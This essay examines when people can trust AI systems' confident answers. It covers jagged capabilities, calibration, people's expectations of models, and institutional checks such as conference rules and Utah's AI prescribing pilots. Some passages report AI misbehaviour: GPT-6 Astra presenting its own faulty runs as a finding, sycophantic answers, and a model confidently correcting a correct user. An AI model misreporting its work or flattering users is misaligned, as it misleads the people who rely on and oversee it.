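People can doubt a very competent adviser because of the adviser's interests. *Living with Ignorance* uses the term "strategic expertise contexts" for situations in which an expert knows more than the listener, but their interests differ enough that the listener has some reason not to trust the expert completely. For example, a surgeon who earns more by operating may know whether a patient needs an operation, but the patient still has some reason to doubt the surgeon's advice.

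This can be a powerful restraint. Suppose a listener suspects that the delegate that is right 90% of the time in all ten fields might endorse a claim whether or not it is true. If the listener puts the chance of this above about one in seven, the endorsement will not raise belief from 20% to above 50%. One conflict of interest could also affect every field at once, for example if the delegate's maker profits whenever people rely on it more. But listeners have to know about the conflict and care about it. The Australian newspaper readers minded a dissenting professor's vested interest much less than they minded the professor being from the wrong field.

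Accountability is another reason. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, notes that philosophers largely agree that scientists who depend on one another's work need trust, not just reliability, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

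The claim that people shouldn't believe an answer unless someone takes responsibility for it seems too strong. If a system has been right a thousand times in a row on one kind of question, its next answer to such a question is evidence even if nobody will take responsibility for it. The claim that people shouldn't act on such an answer is more plausible, because someone harmed by the action will want an explanation and perhaps compensation. Institutions can insist on accountability however much they believe the system, as Medicare does with its rule about who reads scans. But this restraint disappears if a company agrees to take responsibility for everything its system says.

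A delegate might also know all the facts and still have no special authority on a question of values, such as how much schooling a society should give up to save a life. People who disagree with its values could reasonably accept its forecasts and reject its recommendations. In practice they may not separate the two, and a delegate that took one side would probably lose the other side's trust, as the researchers in the abortion experiment did. A delegate could avoid this by telling each listener what they wanted to hear. Bell mentions such sycophancy in language models as a reason to ask when relying on them is justified.

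### Believing someone is not giving them power

Believing a delegate does not by itself give it any right to decide, just as a patient can believe everything a doctor says about an operation and still refuse it. *Epistemology and Politics of AI* examines whether an official who is justified in believing a machine learning system's output is also politically justified in using it, and finds several problems with inferring the second from the first. It applies the principle of public justification, roughly that those who must live with a decision should have good reason to accept the grounds for it. An official may have excellent evidence that a system is accurate but be unable to give citizens such grounds.

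This is a good objection to the view that an accurate delegate ought to rule, but it is less reassuring about what would happen. The listener in the ten-field example kept the right to make all ten decisions, but the delegate determined every one because the listener always acted on whatever seemed more likely than not. An official who signs whatever a trusted adviser recommends is in much the same position. Separating belief from power makes a practical difference only if some limits apply even to advice that people believe. A bank, for example, can require two signatures on every large payment, even when it completely trusts the treasurer who wants to make it.

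## Do AI systems still have areas where their confident answers are unreliable?

In late 2026 the best AI systems still give some confident answers that are wrong, and users often can't tell which ones. The systems are extremely good at problems whose answers people can check, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They are much worse at open-ended work, such as choosing a research question or deciding which result matters. They resemble the imaginary delegate with eight strong fields and two weak ones, except that their weak areas are mostly kinds of task that occur in every subject.

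A system has a jagged capability profile if it is very strong on some tasks and weak on others that look similar or easier. The idea comes from an experiment on management consultants.

### Consultants and GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants and randomly chose who could use GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the consultants worked on 18 product development tasks. Among this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

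The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had deliberately picked a problem that was beyond GPT-4:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and advice on prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average rating for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The consultants who used GPT-4 were wrong more often, but their answers seemed more coherent, so a client who judged the answers by how well they read would have tended to prefer the less accurate groups. Advice on prompting the model didn't help. The consultants who received it did worst, although their 11-point gap from the other GPT-4 users could be due to chance.

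These consultants were working within their own field and still couldn't tell where GPT-4 stopped being useful. But the researchers deliberately chose a problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the experiment can't show how much of the consultants' work was beyond it. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

### Mathematics

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues listed basic mathematics among the tasks that were surprisingly hard for some language models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematical problems, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. The best score was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

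AI has also settled questions that nobody had been able to answer. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these functions always give different outputs for two different inputs that are close together. The conjecture was that any such function on complex numbers also gives different outputs for inputs that are far apart, so you can always work back from the output to the input.

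In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a function of three numbers that breaks this rule:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, the bottom line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. To show that inputs close together always give different outputs, you calculate the Jacobian determinant, which has to be the same non-zero number everywhere. Here it is always −2.

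In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program. They note that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The Jacobian determinant of a typical function this complicated would have 1,299 terms that vary with the input, but in the counterexample all of them cancel out. The two-variable version of the conjecture is still open.

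Mathematicians could check Fable's answer without having to trust it, but they would have been wrong to trust Claude about the history of the same problem. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the conjecture "remains an open problem", most likely because its training data ended before the discovery. It did ask for a source, but it had already corrected a user who was right.

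### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, has tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the requirements it sets for its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and showed it many examples of the house style, but the model produced a cluttered chart with far too much information.

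GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two new ones. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The best result was on a data centre analysis, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

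The two new models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same on Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, a gap that their general scores gave no reason to expect.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. Asking a model to rate its own answer is therefore a poor way to find its weaknesses.

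Epoch's standard is demanding because a model fails a task if it misses a single requirement, so it can be quite close to the standard and still fail nearly every task. Suppose a task has ten requirements (an invented number) and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. At 99% on each, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

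Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. That removal makes it less surprising that no model passed any of the remaining tasks. The test covers only one small organization's work, but it is better evidence about that work than a general benchmark would be.

### Engineering and research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar split within a single research project. It tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors rejected both papers the agents wrote.

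Two papers are a very small sample. Researchers who have spent months on a question may also judge an answer harshly because it differs from their own. But they know the subject well enough to notice when a polished paper hasn't answered the question, which an ordinary reviewer in a hurry might miss.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite this study in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they argue that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The study comes from a project they are involved in, so it isn't independent support for their view. However, results from Epoch, a separate organization, point the same way.

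One plausible cause is how companies train these models. A computer can automatically check millions of proofs and programs and reward the model when they are correct. Nobody can check as easily whether a research question was worth asking, so models get much less practice with reliable feedback on such judgments. Human political forecasters face a similar lack of reliable feedback.

### Whether this is trespassing

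Human experts usually trespass by moving from one subject to another, as Pauling did when he went from chemistry to cancer. The best AI systems also perform better in some subjects than in others, but the differences are small. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics and scored 164 for software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its general index was rising by about 14 points a year. If software scores rise at a similar rate, three points is less than three months of progress.

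The difference between writing the code for an experiment and knowing which experiment to run seems much larger, although both belong to the same discipline. Under Ballantyne's narrow notion of a field, they can be different fields if they need different skills, even when one person does both. An AI system that is excellent at coding experiments but confidently bad at choosing them would then be trespassing when it chooses one.

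Such a system would have the evidence but lack the skill to evaluate it, like the lawyer with the drug trials. Its lack of skill may be harder to notice than the lawyer's, because a language model has read far more than any lawyer. By contrast, when Claude denied that the Jacobian conjecture had a counterexample, it lacked a piece of evidence that a quick search could have supplied.

If we count any question a system gets wrong as outside its field, every mistake becomes trespassing and the idea explains nothing. So we have to predict where a system will be weak before we see its mistakes. One such prediction is that AI is less reliable when nobody can easily check the answer, and the results from Epoch and the AI research study fit it well.

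AI systems can still be confidently wrong on questions that have correct answers. In 2023, GPT-4 users got one such business problem wrong. On Radiology's Last Exam, the best AI models still do worse than radiologists because they make confident mistakes.

Philosophers who deny that AI systems can be experts would also deny that they can trespass, but DiPaolo's worry about misplaced authority still applies. Someone who has seen a system solve famous mathematical problems may trust its advice on which experiment to run.

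The biggest practical difference between an AI system and a human expert is that the AI system has no job title. The Australian newspaper readers could discount a microbiologist's opinion about birds because the article stated the person's profession. The closest substitute for an AI system is to ask whether anyone could easily check the answer. This rule is sensible, but people who follow it will be most doubtful about the answers they can't check, which are the ones where they most need an adviser they can trust.

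### Whether models know their limits

An AI system could make up for its weak areas by being less confident in them, but only if its confidence is accurate on each kind of question, not just on average. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers. If it is right on 95% of the 800 easy questions and 70% of the 200 hard ones, it is right 900 times in all, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But it gets 30% of the hard questions wrong, three times the rate its confidence implies.

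In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues offered an explanation for why models state falsehoods so confidently. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

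The model could still say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile when

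$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is only 80% sure should decline to answer.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
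| GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model was right on 46% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 24% for the older one, so its answers deserved more trust, even though the older model would rank first by number of right answers.

Training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that a careful person wouldn't simply answer, such as those with a false premise or missing information. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers had trained them on most. Kalai and colleagues' account would predict this result if that training rewarded answers and never rewarded declining.

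How far a model could be trusted also depended on the subject. The company Artificial Analysis asked models 6,000 questions on 42 topics for its test *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Only three models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. The topics fell into six broad areas, and the best models in those areas came from three different companies.

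These results are about a year old or more, and newer models may know their limits better. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a recent test in which an AI agent had to work out how an unknown material conducts heat. The agent could run four more experiments and use a simulator, but nobody told it that the simulator might be faulty. It had to give ranges that it was 95% sure contained the true values, so an agent that trusted a bad simulator could give a narrow range that missed the true value.

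When the simulator left out some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Some slightly weaker models became reliable only when they reasoned for as long as they were allowed. This is encouraging, because an agent in this situation has to realize without being told that it should be less certain.

Yet in a pilot experiment at Epoch, GPT-6 Astra mistook the result of its own faulty setup for a discovery. It may be better at finding faults in tools made by others than in its own work. That would fit with models' preference for their own output, but one mistake is too little evidence to establish it.

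### Whether the gaps will last

Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors in 2023, now thinks the best models are close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that the remaining gaps are mainly in taste and judgement, no longer in simple errors. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He estimates that the result would have taken people months, and he found no major factual errors in it.

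The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game in which visitors had to ring bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable wrote confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said about the poems. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick admits it is sometimes hard to tell whether the AI is weak, the instructions were unclear or the user has different taste.

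Other open-ended work has improved quickly too. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, from start to finish. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. At Epoch, the leading Claude model went from meeting 65% of the requirements in October to about 82% in November.

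Some of these gains are weaker evidence than others against the view that the gaps will last. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But a game has a clear measure of success, so everyone already expected this kind of progress.

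OpenAI's models also improved much less than Anthropic's on Epoch's tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same in November, although it scored about five points higher on the general index. If the two rounds are comparable, a model can become clearly more capable overall without getting better at this kind of work.

Models may also fail to learn from their mistakes, and this weakness may be harder to remove. People usually find out where they are weak by learning from mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played the same complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July there was little evidence that they learned from experience. An employee who made GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the text limit would probably remember it next time, but a model may repeat it unless someone changes its instructions or retrains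 it.

Whether the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing depends partly on when you measure it. FrontierMath scores rose by more than 90 percentage points in just over a year, while scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, rose by about 14 points in nine months. The gap between the two grew a lot, but it can hardly grow any more because FrontierMath scores have almost no room left to rise. If models keep improving at freelance work, the gap on these measures will shrink even if they are still getting better at mathematics.

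It seems most likely that AI systems will stop failing at one task after another, as they already have with Epoch's basic charts, while people give them harder work that exposes new weaknesses. The remaining mistakes may also become harder to find. Someone who checks 20 answers will almost certainly find a mistake if one answer in five is wrong, but has an 82% chance of finding none if one in 100 is wrong.

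## Do people discount AI where it is weak, and what could do the job instead?

People discount AI systems on some tasks, but often on the wrong ones, because they tend to judge the systems as they would judge a person. They also tend to think a system's answers are more accurate than they are. Institutions can correct for this by recording how well a system does on each task, getting confidence estimates from it, having specialists check its work or restricting what it may do. Most of these methods stop working when nobody can tell whether an answer is right.

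### Guessing one ability from another

People's belief that an AI model will get one question right depends on how it answered another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this relationship the human generalization function. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* compares it to the way someone may assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar also writes well.

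The researchers asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. So people don't assume that a model with one right answer is good at everything. To find pairs that did change people's minds, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey answers and used it to predict reactions to thousands more pairs. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also seemed to treat a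 mistake on an easy question as a bad sign for harder ones.

When a human student answers one question correctly, it is sensible to expect them to get related questions right, but the same inference can mislead people about AI. The model Llama-2 correctly worked out a quantity in economics, then got basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

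A better model can therefore give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has equal numbers of all three kinds of question. If the user realizes that the first model can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, it will give no wrong answers. If the user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus and trusts it with everything, a third of its answers will be wrong.

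The researchers scored eight real models from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations matched what the models got right. They repeated this for users who needed different levels of confidence before relying on a model. A user who needs 50% confidence thinks that wrongly relying on the model is as bad as wrongly ignoring it. One who needs 99% thinks it is 99 times as bad. These were the scores for the largest model and one of the smallest:

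| Confidence the user needs | GPT-4 | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models in the first row and the worst in the last. But the gap in the last row is tiny, and it depends on 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The table is weak evidence that GPT-4 became worse than a much smaller model, though it is good evidence that GPT-4 lost its advantage when mistakes counted heavily.

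These models are old, and the best current ones no longer fail at basic arithmetic. Users may have adjusted too, as Vafa and colleagues expected they might. But if people still group an AI system's abilities as they would a person's, they will keep missing weaknesses that no person would have.

### Tasks that seem subjective

Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann reported in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as financial advice. When the researchers made a task seem more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it.

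Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found less distrust in experiments published the same year. Participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, even when they were forecasting romantic attraction. Their estimates were numerical, which may have made even attraction seem objective.

Distrusting AI on subjective tasks is a fairly good rule in late 2026, because the best systems are weakest at taste and judgement. But people who follow it will miss errors of judgement in technical work. In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a finding while analysing data, which most people would call an objective task. The rule can also make people too suspicious. Someone who distrusts AI on anything literary might doubt the facts in Mollick's poetry course, though Mollick found no major errors in it.

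### What users think a model knows

Users also have to judge individual answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The paper calls the difference between the two the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and the person can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

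People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Similarly, the mock jurors credited a witness with more expertise when they found the explanation satisfying.

The models' internal confidence contained useful information that their ordinary explanations didn't convey. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to express more doubt where the model was less sure, both gaps narrowed. According to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, developers could train models to explain themselves this way. So at least part of the problem is how the models word their explanations, which is easier to change than how people interpret them.

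### Track records for each task

A track record shows users directly where a system is weak. In the ten-field example, the listener followed the delegate everywhere because they knew only its average accuracy. If someone had scored 20 of the delegate's answers in each field, it would typically have got about 18 right in a strong field and 12 in a weak one. The listener could then have ignored it in the two weak fields.

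Users need a much longer record to confirm that a system is very reliable. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of giving 299 right answers in a row, so users need about 300 in a row to be reasonably sure that the true error rate is below 1%. Doing this for 500 kinds of task would take 150,000 checked answers, and users might have to repeat the checks for each new version of the model.

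Someone also has to decide which tasks count as the same. Llama-2's two football puzzles looked like the same task, but its success on the first was a poor predictor of its success on the second. The draft Rule 707 for American courts would have raised the same problem, since judges would have had to decide whether a system's tests resembled the case in front of them.

Existing benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for such records. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on them, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

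Another approach is to test underlying abilities. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, who argues for testing specialized systems on their tasks and more general ones on their abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) starts with 18 abilities from cognitive science, such as language and spatial reasoning, rates how much of each a task demands, and then reduces the 18 abilities to eight dimensions.

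If the profiles work, an employer could use them to predict how well a system will do a job that nobody has tested it on. But two language models rated the demands, so any mistakes in their ratings would carry over into the profiles. The ability categories come from research on how minds work, and an AI system may fail for reasons they don't capture. The profiles should help an employer choose what to test, but the employer would still need to test the system.

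### Stated confidence

If an AI system reported its confidence accurately, users could tell when to discount its answers without knowing its weak areas. They would see 60% beside some answers and 90% beside others. This could work even within a single task, where a track record gives only an average.

But somebody has to check that stated confidence is accurate on each kind of question, not just on average. Even a good track record can't rule out a false figure on one important question, because changing the stated confidence on one answer in 1,000 moves the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point. This matters most if the system or its maker could gain from that answer, like the surgeon who earns more by operating.

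### Checks by independent specialists

A specialist can catch mistakes that neither the user nor the system has noticed. In the ten-field example, disagreement from one reliable specialist would have been enough to stop the listener from following the delegate. But the example assumed that the specialist and the delegate made mistakes independently, which may not hold if specialists now need AI to read the work they are checking.

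On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, it is too hard for computers to efficiently find approximate answers even slightly better than known methods give. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's own model, Astra, for two of the proof's key claims, and it pieced them together from all over the paper.

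This hardly affects confidence in the conjecture, because a proof-checking program called Lean has verified the proof. Someone still has to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians care about, but that is much easier than following the whole argument. When no program can check the work, specialists who rely on the AI system that produced it could accept its mistakes. Suppose the system makes 100 mistakes and a specialist working independently would catch 80. If the specialist reads the work with the system's help and misses half of those 80, 60 mistakes will remain instead of 20.

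Specialists may also have too much to read. AI lets authors produce papers much faster than reviewers can evaluate them, including papers on subjects the authors barely understand.

### Asking authors to show that they understand

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because, its organizers say, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. These authors may be trespassers, but their papers can look like the work of specialists, without the usual signs of an outsider, such as clumsy terminology.

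STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. Each author may submit at most five papers, and the conference posts submissions publicly with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must say how.

Authors also have to submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the paper on camera. It should cover the main ideas of the proofs and why the results matter. STOC's instructions let authors use AI to prepare the slides and organize the talk, but a human author has to give it.

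The video probably deters people who know almost nothing about their own paper. It works less well against an author who memorizes an AI-written talk, because nobody can interrupt with a question. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos. A live interview would be a better test, as cross-examination is for an expert witness, but organizers could hardly hold one for each of 1,665 papers.

They may, however, reject a paper because its talk is poor, without considering whether the proof is good. STOC could then turn away a correct result because its author doesn't understand it. That would be a mistake for a journal whose only aim was to publish true theorems, but it makes more sense for a conference, where people come to hear talks and ask questions. The organizers describe the rules as experiments.

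Other conferences rely more on authors to be honest. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that their conference on fairness and accountability in computing banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will now allow it. Authors must disclose substantial uses and take full responsibility for the work. Taking responsibility gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't ensure that they can spot the paper's mistakes.

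### Permission for each task: the Utah pilot

An institution can also let an AI system act only on tasks where it has been shown to be reliable. Users may still believe what the system says on other subjects, but it can't act on those subjects. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an appointment.

Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and must choose from options approved in advance. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients who need other medication go to the company's clinicians.

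Physicians do less checking as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
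| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve the move in writing.

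These are sensible conditions, but 100 patients is a small sample. A system that physicians would agree with 93% of the time would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no such harm in 500 patients. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because serious harm is unlikely and most patients can stop using them. A state that wanted to let AI prescribe heart drugs would need far more patients.

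The third stage is good at catching recurring mistakes. If the system makes the same mistake ten times in a month, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including it at least once. But it has only a 10% chance of catching a mistake that happens once, unless the patient reports a problem. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to this feature of Utah's pilots before Nolla's began, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

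The list of treatments limits the harm from a bad prescription, but not from a missed diagnosis. A patient might use acne cream for months on something that isn't acne. Someone has to notice that such a patient doesn't belong in the programme, and if the AI system is responsible for this, the pilot depends on it recognising cases it can't handle.

The physicians are not entirely independent either, since one of those overseeing the pilot, Zaid Fadul, is Nolla's chief medical adviser. He told KSL that he would like to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Good results with acne would be little evidence about influenza, but people who have seen the system succeed may expect it to succeed again, as respondents did in Vafa and colleagues' survey.

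### Separate permission for each class of drug

Utah dealt with this problem more carefully in an earlier pilot, which from January 2026 let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that clinicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a good record with one class would not let the system work unsupervised on another.

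The State of Utah reported in early slides that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as with one another. The rate at which reviewers agree with one another is a better standard than a fixed 95%. If two physicians agree only 90% of the time, a system as good as either of them might well miss that target. The state also reported that the pilot had dropped one drug from the list and begun an outside evaluation.

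Specialists still objected to the way the state had granted permission. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late and urged the state to stop the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot going, but officials say they involved board members in planning Nolla's pilot.

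Utah may not be able to authorize these systems on its own. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal approval first.

### When no specialist can check the answer

A dermatologist can judge whether a prescription for acne cream is reasonable. If no specialist could judge an AI system's answer, people could compare it with the answers of other AI systems. But if the systems had learned the same mistake from similar training data, their agreement would add little evidence.

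Track records and stated confidence can still help people judge AI if events eventually show who was right. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by Terence Tao in which AI produces a cancer treatment that passes a large clinical trial, although no human understands how the AI found it. A dying patient could reasonably take it, because a trial shows whether patients get better even if no one understands why. The Mayo Clinic also used trials to test vitamin C. But doctors who didn't understand the cancer treatment would find it harder to predict how it would affect patients unlike those in the trial.

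Both methods fail when no later event will settle the question. For example, if a government follows an AI system's advice to fund one research programme instead of another, it may never learn what the other would have achieved. The system's record on mathematical proofs would be a poor guide, because even if its confidence is accurate on proofs, it could be far too high on research policy.

Task-by-task permission lasts longest, because a government can limit what a system does even if it can't judge the system's reasoning. But Utah's test for loosening the limits would no longer work. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 99% of the time, physicians do so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree only about 89% of the time, so the system would miss the 95% agreement target, mostly because it was right when the physicians were wrong.

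The government could instead loosen the limits based on patient outcomes, or let the system make only decisions that are easy to reverse. Neither approach would help with a large, irreversible decision whose results nobody can compare with those of the alternative.
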